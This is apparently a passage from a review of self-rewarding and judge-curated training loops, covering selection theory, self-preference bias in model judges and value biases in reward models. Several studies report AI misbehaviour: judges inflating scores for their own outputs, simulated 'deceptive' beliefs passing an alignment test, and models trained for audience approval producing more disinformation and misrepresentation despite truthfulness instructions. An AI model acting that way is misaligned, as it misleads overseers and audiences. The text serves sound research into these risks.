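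Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed a loop in which users pick their favourite from several generated images and the next model trains on the picks. Nothing in the derivation is specific to images, so $x$ can just as well stand for an answer to the radio dilemma. In each round, the current model $p_t$ produces $K$ answers and the judge keeps one. Every answer has a reward $r(x)$, a number that expresses how much the judge likes it, and the probability that the judge keeps answer $k$ is

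$$\frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{r(x_j)}}$$

The judge favours answers with higher rewards but sometimes keeps one with a lower reward. If two answers' rewards differ by 0.405, the judge picks the higher-reward answer in 60% of direct comparisons.

Suppose the next model reproduces the mix of kept answers exactly. With many candidates, the sum in the denominator is close to $K$ times the average of $e^{r}$, so an answer's chance of being kept is proportional to $e^{r(x)}$. The share of each answer in the next model is then

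$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

where the denominator is the average of $e^{r}$ over the current model's answers. Each round multiplies the odds between two answers by the exponential of their difference in reward. After $t$ rounds, the factor is $e^{t\,r(x)}$, the same as after one ideal DPO run with $\beta = 1/t$. Ten rounds with a mild judge correspond to a $\beta$ of 0.1, the value that Yuan and colleagues used.

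In this example, a model recommends knocking on the neighbour's door in 60% of its answers and writing to the landlord in the other 40%. In each round, the first judge in the table multiplies the odds of knocking by 1.5, and the second multiplies the odds of writing by 1.5. In the last column, the first judge chooses between only two candidates.

| Round | Share knocking, judge favours knocking | Entropy (bits) | Share knocking, judge favours letter | Entropy (bits) | Share knocking, judge favours knocking, two candidates |
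|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0.97 | 60% | 0.97 | 60% |
| 1 | 69% | 0.89 | 50% | 1.00 | 65% |
| 2 | 77% | 0.78 | 40% | 0.97 | 69% |
| 4 | 88% | 0.52 | 23% | 0.78 | 77% |
| 8 | 97.5% | 0.17 | 6% | 0.31 | 89% |

If a judge prefers the advice to knock in only 60% of comparisons, that advice becomes nearly universal within eight rounds. Narrowing and amplification occur together here because the same multiplication causes both. Each point that shifts from the minority view to the majority view moves the average further in the direction it already leaned.

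A judge that disagrees with the model, like the second judge, first weakens the model's leaning and makes its advice more varied, then reverses the leaning, and only then narrows the range of advice. Repeated selection moves the model toward the judge's preferences, whatever the model's initial leaning. Amplification in the strict sense therefore requires a judge that shares the model's leaning, which is a natural worry when a model judges its own answers.

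The last column shows that choosing among fewer candidates slows the process. Ferbach and colleagues point out that one round of choosing among $K$ candidates can multiply an answer's probability by at most $K$, so a choice between two can at most double it.

### What the theorem says will disappear

Ferbach and colleagues also prove where such a loop ends. They assume that the rewards of the starting model's answers have a ceiling $r_*$, and that the starting model has some chance of producing answers as close to this ceiling as one likes. They also assume that each model trains only on kept answers and learns their distribution perfectly. Then

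$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[e^{r}] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}] + \frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\text{Var}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}{e^{r_*}}$$

The average of $e^{r}$ rises in each round by at least an amount proportional to the variance of $e^{r}$. In the example, $e^{r}$ is 1.5 for knocking and 1 for the letter, so the average starts at 1.3 and the variance at 0.06. With many candidates, the theorem guarantees a gain of at least 0.04 in the first round, and the actual gain is 0.046. Since the average cannot exceed the ceiling, the gains over all rounds have a finite sum, and so do the variances. The variance therefore shrinks to zero, and the average rises to the ceiling.

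Repeated selection drives the variance of the rewards to zero, but the answers can still vary. The factor applied to an answer depends only on its reward, so two answers with equal rewards always keep their relative shares. By a further theorem, if the starting model gives the top-rated answers any probability, the loop converges to the starting distribution restricted to those answers. Suppose a model recommends knocking in 50% of answers, the letter in 30% and patience in 20%, and the judge rates the first two equally and patience lower. Patience disappears, knocking and the letter settle at 62.5% and 37.5%, and entropy levels off at 0.95 bits, down from 1.49.

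This protection is fragile because, in finite batches, chance slowly removes one of the tied answers, as it does under neutral copying. The tie also has to be exact, because if the judge's scores favor knocking just enough to raise its odds against the letter by 2% per round, those odds double every 35 rounds. A judge that gives coarse marks, such as whole numbers from 0 to 5, leaves more answers tied than one that ranks every answer.

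The choice of reward determines how much the highest-scoring outputs can vary. In one test on artificial data, Ferbach and colleagues trained a model on points from eight clusters and rewarded closeness to the centre of one of them. They gave every point within a certain radius of that centre the same reward so that repeated training would not collapse the outputs to a single point. The model's outputs ended up in that one cluster, still spread out within the radius.

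Selection can also narrow a trait that the judge was never meant to score. The researchers pretrained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes such as aeroplanes and cats. In each round the model made 50,000 images, and a selection rule kept 2,500 for retraining. When the reward was a classifier's probability that an image showed an aeroplane, aeroplanes came to dominate within ten rounds, as expected. In a second run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose. The proportions of the ten classes still became steadily more unequal, because the classifier is more confident about some kinds of picture than others. A judge that rewards clear writing could shift a model's values in the same way if one side of an issue is easier to express clearly.

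Mixing original data into every round limits the damage. If half of the training data in the radio example always came from the original 60/40 model, knocking would settle at 68% instead of taking over. Ferbach and colleagues prove a general limit on how far the model can drift from the reference data, but only when the judge's picks make up less than $1/K$ of the training set, where $K$ is the number of candidates. With four candidates and a sixth of the data coming from the judge, no answer can become more than 2.5 times as probable as it was in the reference data. In their image experiment, two thirds of the data were real, and the classes stayed roughly equal while the average reward still rose a little. The theorem probably doesn't guarantee that stability, because the run kept only one image in twenty.

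### Price's equation and the breeder's equation

The reweighting formula requires a reward for every possible answer, which nobody has for a real judge. Evolutionary biologists face a similar difficulty, and two of their equations need only averages over a group. George Price, a chemist who turned to evolutionary theory, derived the first. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, gives it as

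$$\Delta \bar z = \text{Cov}(w_i, z_i) + \mathbb{E}(w_i\,\Delta z_i)$$

In a training loop, $z_i$ can be the value score of answer $i$, and $w_i$ its number of copies in the training data relative to the average answer. $\Delta z_i$ is the difference between that answer's score and the average score of what the model learns to produce from it. The first part of the sum is selection, and the second is transmission, which covers all changes between parent and offspring.

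In the radio dilemma, five of the eight answers advised knocking, and the judge kept three, all in favour of knocking. If knocking scores 1 and anything else 0, the average starts at 0.625. Each kept answer has a weight of 8/3 and each dropped one a weight of 0, so the selection term is +0.375. If the retrained model then recommends knocking only 80% of the time, the transmission term is −0.20, and the average rises by 0.175. The prior and any other imperfection of training act through the transmission term.

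Gardner stresses that the equation is an identity and predicts nothing by itself. Critics have compared it to a footballer saying his team will win by scoring more goals than its opponents, and Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs exactly that information. The equation is useful for a training loop because it splits the selection term into two factors, the variance of the trait and the slope of the line that relates fitness to the trait. A judge therefore can't move a value on which all the candidates agree, or one that is unrelated to its choices.

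The breeder's equation does make a prediction:

$$R = h^2 S$$

Here $S$, the selection differential, is the gap between the average of the selected parents and the average of the whole group. Heritability, $h^2$, is the fraction of this gap that reappears in the next generation, and $R$ is the resulting change. *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations* points out that $S$ is the first term of Price's equation, and a study of oaks, *Greater climate change adaptation potential in populations of Quercus macrocarpa*, calculates it as a covariance in this way. *The role of selection and evolution in changing parturition date* found that red deer females that gave birth earlier had more offspring over their lives. The selection differential was 1.37 days towards earlier births, but heritability was only 0.17, so the predicted change was about a quarter of a day per generation.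 In the radio example, the model takes up 0.175 of a gap of 0.375, a "heritability" of 47%.

Breeders also break $S$ down into the product of three factors: the spread of the trait, its correlation with the criterion for selection, and the strictness of the selection. In a training loop, the first two are the spread of the trait among the candidate answers and its agreement with the judge's scores. Strictness is how many standard deviations the kept answers' average score is above the average for all candidates. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, keeping the best two of six answers gives a strictness of about one, so $S$ is roughly spread times agreement. Keeping the best one of 30 gives a strictness of about two, which would roughly double $S$.

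### A test with two planted traits

An experiment published as a forum post in July 2026 applied these equations to language models that train on their own selected answers. Its author fine-tuned versions of two open models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, to have either a preference for risky gambles or a tendency towards insecure code. In each round, the model wrote six answers to every prompt. A judge compared each answer with an alternative and kept the two that compared best, and the model was trained on those two with supervised fine-tuning. The trait was then measured again on a separate set of prompts. The experiment varied the judge and the sources of the six candidates and the alternatives.

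For gambling, the value score was the share of answers that chose the risky option. For code, the frozen base model read the trained model's replies to three questions about its coding habits and scored from 0 to 1 how insecure those habits sounded. The code score therefore measures how a model describes itself and would not show whether its code had become worse. The author computed spread and agreement within the six answers to each prompt, then averaged them over the prompts in a round.

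The simplest forecasting rule was that the next model's value would equal the average value of the kept answers, which is the breeder's equation with a heritability of 1. The author tested the rule by excluding each experimental condition in turn. Over 340 rounds, its average error was 0.081, compared with 0.128 for a forecast of no change. The improvement is modest because the value often moved little in a single round and the measurements were noisy.

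The other half of the forecast, made before the judge chooses any answers, did well. In 367 rounds with recorded judge scores, the product of spread and agreement explained 80% of the variance ($R^2 = 0.80$) in the gap between the kept answers and all the candidates. This fits the breeder's breakdown of $S$, because keeping two of six candidates makes the strictness factor close to 1.

Measurements from the first round were enough to forecast a run's final value with an average error of 0.118 on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.431 for assuming no change. The forecast kept the first round's spread, agreement and mix of candidates fixed and applied the rule repeatedly. The error of the no-change forecast is also the average distance the value moved. It was 0.31 one round ahead and 0.43 four rounds ahead, so most of the movement came at the start.

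A shrinking spread would make the average move early and then plateau. For a trait that an answer either shows or lacks, the standard deviation is 0.50 when half of the answers show it, 0.30 at 90% and 0.14 at 98%. As the judge moves the average towards one end, it leaves less variation for selection to act on. This slows amplification, and a developer who saw the value level off might wrongly conclude that the judge had stopped favouring one side.

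Agreement was harder to forecast than spread because it depends on which answers the judge compares, and training changes those answers. Suppose a judge favors confident advice. If a model's risky answers are the confident ones, agreement with risk is positive, but after a few rounds the cautious answers may become confident too, which would weaken that agreement. In one set of runs that differed only in the random seed, which determines the random choices during training and sampling, the value rose in some runs and fell in others. A forecast that holds agreement at its first-round level can't predict this, and changes in agreement caused most of the remaining error.

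To imitate such wandering, the author added random noise where the value is measured, where the judge selects and where the model trains. The simulated runs changed direction 1.22 times on average, and the real runs 1.20 times. The final values had a standard deviation of 0.387 in the simulated runs and 0.370 in the real ones. The largest standard deviation possible on a scale from 0 to 1 is 0.5, so the real runs ended very far apart. They did so partly because they used different judges. The bands that should have contained 80% of final values contained 89%, so they were slightly too wide.

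Two interventions tested whether spread and agreement cause the value to move or only accompany the movement. In the first, the candidates had become nearly identical and the value had stopped moving. Adding answers from the base model restored the spread, and the judge's preference then moved the value again. In the second, a run had climbed close to the top of the risk scale under a base-model judge. Replacing that judge with a rule that always favoured the least risky answer set agreement to −1, and the value came back down. Each intervention was a single run, so the results show that changing spread or agreement can move the value but give little idea of how reliably.

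The project took five weeks, as part of a training course. It covers two small models, two planted traits and short loops with one training method, and DPO might behave differently. Its forecasts are about the average value, so it provides better evidence on amplification, or its reversal, than on narrowing. Even so, it is the only result in this section that measures how selection affects something like a value in a language model over several rounds.

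### How strict the judge is and what it rewards

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) uses a simulation without language models to separate how strict selection is from what it selects for. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs. Every belief has a score on an alignment test and a true value, which is its actual effect on the world. A setting $\rho$ fixes the correlation between the two. Models that do well on the test are copied more often into the next generation.

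With $\rho$ at 0, the surviving beliefs had an average true value of −0.03, and 35% were deceptive, meaning that they scored well on the test but were harmful. With $\rho$ at 1, the average was 0.40 and no deceptive beliefs were left. Average test performance ended between about 0.39 and 0.43 in every case, so test scores would not have revealed the difference. The strictness of selection had little effect on where values ended up, unlike the agreement measured by $\rho$. Across all the strictness settings Eicher tried, the final true value stayed between 0.17 and 0.23, and stricter selection mostly brought the population there sooner. These runs introduced no new beliefs after the start, so they are simpler than a model that keeps writing new answers.

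### Judges who disagree with each other

The training loop follows the judges' choices even when they do not reflect the preferences the developer wants. *An Evolutionary Perspective on AI Alignment (Student Abstract)* illustrates this with a game-theoretic model of training on human feedback, in which behaviour that earns more reward becomes more common. In the model, training leads to aligned behaviour under ideal conditions but rewards misalignment if the human judge's choices are biased.

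Most real sets of judges are mixed. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, extend the reweighting formula to a loop in which a fraction $\phi$ of the users are hostile and choose by a different reward $\tilde r$:

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\left[(1-\phi)\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]} + \phi\,\frac{e^{\tilde r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{\tilde r}]}\right]$$

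Whether the loop still serves the honest users depends on the covariance between the two rewards. If it is positive, the honest users' average reward keeps rising until it reaches its maximum. If it is negative, this is no longer guaranteed, and the average may oscillate or fall. The loop can still serve the honest users in that case if the honest majority outweighs the others.

The formula also implies that a small group of judges with strong opposing views can keep both pieces of advice in circulation. If 80% of the judges multiply the odds of knocking by 1.5 and the other 20% multiply the odds of the letter by 4, the share of knocking rises from 60% to two thirds and stays there. As the letter becomes rarer, each one that remains has a bigger effect on the minority's choices, and the two groups' effects balance when knocking reaches two thirds. If the minority preferred the letter only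 as mildly as the majority prefers knocking, knocking would take over.

Wei and Zhang used CIFAR-10 and users who ranked the ten classes in a fixed order. They flipped 20% of the preference labels that determined which images the loop kept. With random flips, the model still produced a fair number of images from the two favourite classes, although results varied considerably between runs. When an algorithm chose the most damaging labels to flip, the model ended up producing mostly the three least popular classes. Image quality did not noticeably decline. Adding real data moved the mix of classes back towards that of the real data, but not closer to what the users wanted.

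Tastes can also change from one round to the next. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models a population of copies of an AI agent that all face the same choice between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. The environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and the rule in the other 20%, and only copies that made the rewarded choice reproduce. A population that always chooses the task dies out the first time the rule is rewarded. The population that grows fastest in the long run splits its copies 80 to 20 between the task and the rule, although each copy succeeds only 68% of the time.

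This result applies to selection among whole populations, each with its own fixed mixture, and it requires every unrewarded copy to fail completely. Selection among one model's answers works differently. If a judge multiplied the odds of knocking by 1.5 in eight rounds out of ten and the odds of the letter by 1.5 in the other two, the share of knocking would still rise from 60% to about 94%. Changing tastes slow this rise but don't prevent it unless the changes balance out. Changing tastes might preserve a mixture if a developer chose among several models, each with its own mixture, and discarded the ones that failed.

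### Judging by resemblance to a narrow set

Many filters for generated data keep the answers that most resemble a set of trusted examples, rather than scoring each answer on its merits. Such a filter works only as well as the trusted set covers the range of good answers. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) study institutions such as hospitals and banks, which cannot pool their data and have to check generated examples against their own small and unrepresentative records. A developer who filters answers about neighbour disputes by comparing them with a few dozen approved replies is in much the same position.

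Qiao and colleagues represent the data as a multidimensional bell curve. In each round, the model generates new examples, a filter keeps the fraction closest to a target point, and the model then learns the average and variance of all the data so far, including the original data. Keeping the old data normally protects the variance well. In theory, a loop that added 100 new examples per round without a filter would keep about 98% of the original variance on average, however long it ran. They prove that with the filter, the average moves to the target and the variance goes to zero, even though the loop never discards accumulated data. The variance shrinks as a power of the number of rounds, quickly at first and then more slowly.

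Their equations show how fast a single value narrows when its average already lies at the target. If the filter keeps the closest half of the answers, about 14% of the original variance is left after ten rounds. If it keeps the closest 90%, about 45% is left. If each round's data replaced the old data instead of being added to it, less than 1% would remain in both cases.

When the target is at the model's average, the filter removes answers on both sides, so the values narrow without amplification because the average doesn't move. The judge appears to work well because every kept answer looks typical. If the target lies to one side of the average, the values shift toward it as well as narrow. Equal rewards don't prevent narrowing here because the score has a single peak, whereas the score in Ferbach's test on artificial data had a flat top.

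The proofs assume bell-shaped data, a filter that keeps a fixed fraction of each batch, and a model that starts close enough to the target. In a simulation with 200 examples per round, collapse was fast when new data replaced the old and slower when data accumulated, as predicted. Opinions that fall into separate camps are not bell-shaped. A reference set that included several camps would have several peaks, so a filter based on it could keep more than one camp.

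## What model judges and simulated audiences favour

Repeated selection moves a model towards whatever its judge rewards. Developers usually ask the judge which answer is more helpful, or which message a simulated customer would choose, and rarely ask it to score values. Any value preferences the judge has therefore affect the result indirectly.

### A model that scores its own answers

Yuan and colleagues started from Llama 2 70B, a pretrained model from Meta. They used SFT to train it on 3,200 highly rated human answers from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations, and on 1,630 examples of how to judge an answer. People had ranked the answers in the judging examples but had not scored them or explained their rankings, so the researchers had a model write a justification and a score for each answer. They kept those whose scores put the answers in the same order as the human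 ranking.

The scoring prompt adds one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The fourth point also requires that the answer be "clearly written from an AI Assistant's perspective". None of the criteria concerns the position an answer takes, so two equally well-written replies to the radio dilemma should get the same score whether they recommend knocking on the neighbour's door or writing to the landlord. But the researchers averaged three scores per answer, which made ties rarer than with single whole-number scores, so a slight tendency to find one kind of advice more useful could decide which answer scores higher. The wording of the prompt also matters. With a different five-point prompt, the same model ranked only 26.6% of pairs as people had, compared with 65.1% with the original prompt.

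In each round, a fixed chat model wrote new questions modelled mostly on the human data. The current model then wrote candidate answers at a temperature of 0.7 with a cutoff on improbable tokens, which favours common answers even before any judging. The researchers ran DPO on the answers the model itself had scored best and worst. Adding only the best answers as training examples did not help.

| Measure | SFT on conversations only | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
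|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked as people ranked them | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Complete rankings that matched | 10.1% | 13.1% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Score on MT-Bench, a test of conversations (out of 10) | 6.85 | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| Comparisons won against the SFT-only model | – | 30.5% | 49.2% | 62.5% |
| Average answer length (probably in characters) | not given | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

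The model improved at both answering and judging, although the new training data contained no judging examples. Yuan and colleagues suggest that it became a better judge because it became better at following instructions in general. It improved little at mathematics and logical reasoning, which they take as a sign that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has.

Answers also more than doubled in length. Another model, GPT-4, judged most of the comparisons, and *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that both model judges and reward models (models trained to output a single score) favour longer answers. The researchers' own blind comparisons on 50 prompts agreed with GPT-4 that later models were better, but people may like longer answers too, so this doesn't separate length from quality. Longer answers could widen or narrow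 the range of values, since the extra text might mention several courses of action, which the point for coverage encourages, or elaborate on a single one.

Yuan and colleagues measured neither, and they list safety evaluation as future work. Their agreement figures come from 541 held-out examples rated for general quality, so a judge could reach 81.7% agreement while consistently favouring one side of contested questions. They also ran only three rounds in one setting.

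### Scores that rise while variety falls

Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, did measure variety in a similar loop. They trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on mathematics, general knowledge and programming, and checked the models' answers against an answer key. In each round, the current model wrote 50 answers to every problem. One version of the loop ran SFT on the correct answers, another ran DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, and a third alternated between the two.

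Accuracy rose in all of them and levelled off after four or five rounds. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Mistral 7B went from 61.8% to 68.9% with repeated SFT, 71.0% with repeated DPO and 72.8% with alternation. In the Mistral models, variety fell in every version of the loop, whether the researchers measured it by distinct word sequences, similarity of meaning or the number of different equations in the solutions. DPO preserved slightly more variety of meaning than SFT.

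Both correct and incorrect answers became less varied. The judge's preferences cannot easily explain the loss among correct answers, because an answer key rewards them all equally, and under ideal reweighting, answers with equal rewards keep their relative shares. That loss probably came from the sampling settings (a temperature of 0.75 and a cutoff) or from the training itself, so an impartial judge does not guarantee that variety survives.

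The loop also seems to have taught the models little new. Wu and colleagues collected the problems that a later model solved at the first attempt but the first model had not. When they gave the first model up to 64 attempts, it solved nearly all of them. Repeated training had mostly raised the probability of answers the first model could already give. This is useful for mathematics problems, where the answers that lose probability are mostly wrong, but in a dispute between neighbours those answers may be reasonable minority positions.

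To test generalization, Wu and colleagues trained on GSM8K and tested on algebra problems from a harder collection. Repeated SFT and alternating between SFT and DPO both lowered accuracy there. Repeated DPO raised it but widened the gap between the easiest and hardest problems. Wu and colleagues suspect that the loss of variety weakens generalization, but they didn't test this directly. The DPO results count somewhat against a simple link, because overall accuracy on the new problems rose while variety fell.

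### Judges and their own writing

Outside mathematics there is often no answer key, and a model acting as judge may favour text because the text is its own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models judged their own and one another's medical answers. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the rest of the panel did. Even the models that wrote some of the weakest answers did this.

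Researchers dispute how much of this self-preference is bias. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers and found that stronger models preferred themselves more, largely because their answers were better. Harmful self-preference, where a judge prefers its own wrong answer, persisted mainly when the judge was weak at the task. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that a judge may also choose its own wrong answer because it cannot solve the question, regardless of who wrote the answers. They compared each judge's votes on its own answers with its votes on another model's. In this comparison, only 51% of the examples in earlier findings remained statistically significant, although these accounted for 89.6% of the total self-preference.

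Which model wrote a text may also matter less than its style. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that models share a preference for model-written text, with no detectable extra preference for their own. But *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that self-preference persists when judges follow detailed criteria, and that it is stronger for answers a judge recognizes as its own.

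If every candidate in a loop comes from the same model, a bonus for that model's own text raises all the scores equally and doesn't affect which answers are selected. The bias matters when a developer adds outside answers to restore lost variety, because the judge may reject them. It could also affect a closed loop if judges favour text typical of their own output, since a model's unusual answers would then score lower than its usual ones.

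*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found some evidence that models favour text in their own style. The researchers asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini to rewrite 100 Yoruba-to-English translations by an outside system, each in its own style. GPT-4 and Gemini had underrated the originals. All three models rated the rewritten texts more generously relative to their real quality, which had mostly declined.

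Their main experiment tested self-refinement, in which a model criticizes its own answer, rewrites it and keeps the new version if it gives that version a higher score, with no change to its weights. Translations could score from 0 (perfect) down to −25, and bias was the model's score minus the score from a human or a reference-based metric. On translations from Yoruba, which a graduate student scored, GPT-4's bias grew from 8.06 to 14.6 over ten refinements and Gemini's from 9.62 to 17.6. The translations did not become measurably more accurate, though separate measurements showed that the texts became more fluent and easier to understand. In one example about diabetic mice, GPT-4 raised its score for its own translation from −11 to 0 over two rewrites, while the human score was −11 both before and after.

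Choosing among more candidates made the overrating worse. Xu and colleagues had three open models generate between 1 and 32 translations, score them and pick a winner, as in a self-rewarding loop. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the bias was 8.75 with one candidate and 20.9 with 32. This is probably because the highest score in a large set often belongs to an answer the judge has overrated, so stricter selection also selects more strongly for the judge's mistakes. The researchers did not train on the winners, so the study doesn't show how far the bias would have grown over several rounds.

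### The theoretical case for self-rewarding

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* that such loops stabilize instead of degenerating. In their theory, the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability the current model assigns to that answer. This simplifies Yuan and colleagues' method, in which the model scores answers against written criteria, but it captures the idea of training a model on its own judgments. Each round is a DPO-style update that raises this reward while keeping the new model close to the old one.

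Let $y^*$ be a model's most probable answer to a prompt. A round succeeds if the model gives $y^*$ a high probability afterwards. Whether this is possible depends on the model's initial confidence, which the theory measures by $\kappa_0$, the average over prompts of 1 divided by the initial probability of $y^*$. If the model gives $y^*$ a 60% chance on every prompt, $\kappa_0$ is 1.67. For long texts, $\kappa_0$ is much larger. If the most likely token has at most a 90% chance at each of 100 steps along $y^*$, then $y^*$ has a probability of at most 0.003%, and $\kappa_0$ is about 38,000 or more. A single round is then unreliable unless it uses far more than 38,000 examples.

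Over $T$ rounds with $n$ examples each, the probability that the final model gives its favourite answer a share of $1-\delta$ or less is at most about

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\,\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}} + (1+\sqrt{nc})^{-(T-1)/2}\,\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\right)$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here $c$ is the lowest probability that any model in the chain gives its favourite answer on any prompt, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap, in log-probability, between the favourite and the runner-up. The part that depends on the starting model shrinks exponentially as rounds accumulate. Fu and colleagues conclude that repetition lets a loop recover from a poor start, and that after enough rounds only the sample size and the difficulty of the problem matter.

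The result assumes that the model class contains the ideal updated model, that $c$ and $\gamma$ stay above zero in every round, and that a regularization setting shrinks as the sample grows. The condition on $c$ weakens the conclusion considerably. Because $c$ also covers the starting model, $\kappa_0$ is at most $1/c$, so the second term in the brackets is never larger than the first. Further rounds can therefore at most halve the bound, however poor the starting model is.

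The definition of success is a bigger problem for values. It requires the model to give the same answer nearly every time, which is complete narrowing, but it doesn't require that answer to be good. The ideal update raises each answer's probability to a power above 1 and rescales the results. With a power of 1.25, this is equivalent to sampling at a temperature of 0.8 and retraining on the output, and a 60/40 split between knocking and the letter becomes 98/2 in ten rounds. The update never changes the order of the answers, so the advice that the model favoured at the start stays on top. This helps with a mathematics problem that the model usually gets right, but in the radio dilemma it narrows the range of advice and strengthens the model's initial preference.

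### When the judge changes too

In this theory, the judge and the model are identical, so they cannot diverge. Sarr (2026), in *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play*, kept them separate in a simulation small enough to calculate exactly. A small neural network (the policy) generates sequences of four tokens from a vocabulary of eight. Each of the 4,096 possible sequences has a fixed true quality that is hidden from the judge. The judge is another small network, trained beforehand to agree partly with the true quality, and it scores the policy's sequences. Both networks then keep training, the judge on the policy's outputs.

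Over five runs with different random seeds, the average quality of the policy's output rose in the first iteration and then almost stopped improving. The policy's entropy collapsed, and by the third iteration it produced nearly the same sequence every time. The judge's scores kept rising, but their correlation with true quality fell to 0.449 by the end, while a judge frozen at the start kept a correlation of 0.718. Sarr attributes the drop to the policy's outputs narrowing so much that the judge was learning from an ever smaller part of the possible outputs.

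Average quality ended at 1.61 with the frozen judge, almost the same as the 1.59 with the drifting one, probably because the frozen judge kept its original errors. Updating the judge only once for every ten policy updates gave 1.91, and constant correction with the true quality gave 2.21. The policy could therefore have improved further in this simulation with a more reliable judge. The simulation has no language and only one scale of quality, so it cannot represent two positions that are both defensible.

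Yuan and colleagues' judge, in contrast, agreed with people slightly more in each round. But they measured its agreement on answers from Open Assistant, not on the new answers that the loop produced. Results on self-refinement suggest that a model is most likely to overrate its own new answers, so their figures do not rule out drift within the loop.

### Values that judges inherit

Some judges favour particular values without being asked to. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models, which developers build by retraining a language model on preference data. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. One developer had trained two of the models on the same preference data. The one built on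 Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to variants of "Freedom".

Reward models built on Llama ranked words about agency, such as "success" and "capability", higher than those built on Gemma did, while the Gemma models ranked words about communion, such as "friends" and "relationships", higher. This medium-sized effect held across 54 versions of the question and two lists of words that psychologists had classified. The same difference appeared in the probabilities of the underlying language models, including versions without any post-training. When the researchers trained their own reward models on identical data, the difference reappeared and was durable.

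Amplification needs a judge that shares the model's leaning, which is likely when both come from the same base model, even if the preference data is neutral. However, Christian and colleagues tested single words, and a reward model that scores "Freedom" highly might not give high scores to answers about individual rights in a neighbour dispute.

Using several judges from different companies may not help much. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three models as judges, chosen because their political leanings differed. Grok-4.1 was the furthest right of the models it had tested, and GPT-4.1-mini the furthest left. The three judges still agreed closely (0.84 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement), and they strongly penalized a clearly right-leaning control answer. This suggests that models with different opinions can judge alike, but the judges' task was to identify political leaning, so it does not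 show which answers they would keep in a training loop.

### Training for a simulated audience's approval

A simulated audience replaces the single judge with a group of characters. *Moloch's Bargain* tested this setup with two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, in three competitive settings. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronics products, campaign statements from biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. Each setting had 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing.

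The audience consisted of 20 personas, all played by GPT-4o-mini. Each read two competing messages, wrote down its thoughts and chose one. The researchers then trained the model for a single round with each of two methods. The first, SFT, taught it to reproduce the message that most personas chose, along with the reasoning behind it. The second, text feedback, also taught it to predict what all 20 personas had thought. GPT-4o then checked the messages for several kinds of harmful content, such as false claims about a product. The instructions had asked the models to stay truthful.

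The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is the percentage of comparisons in which the simulated audience chose the trained model over the original, minus 50 percentage points.

| Setting | Model | Approval gain | Harmful content | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.52 | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.93 | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
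| Elections | Qwen | 3.04 | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.04 | Populist rhetoric | 26.69% | 29.87% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.87 | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.87 | Populist rhetoric | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.51 | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.51 | Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.60% | 1.86% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.43 | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |
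| Social media | Llama | 2.43 | Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 0.98% | 1.37% |

Harmful content increased in every row except disinformation in Llama's social media posts. Some of the increases were small in absolute terms. For example, Qwen's sales pitches contained about four more misrepresentations per 1,024, with almost no gain in approval. The clearest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where the number containing disinformation rose from about 17 to 49.

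The gains in approval carried over to people in the one case the researchers tested. Human participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the simulated result. The harms depended more on who was in the audience. When the researchers replaced the biographies with demographic profiles, such as age, sex, education and income, approval rose at least as much on average. Populist rhetoric and misrepresentation increased again, but election disinformation did not change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

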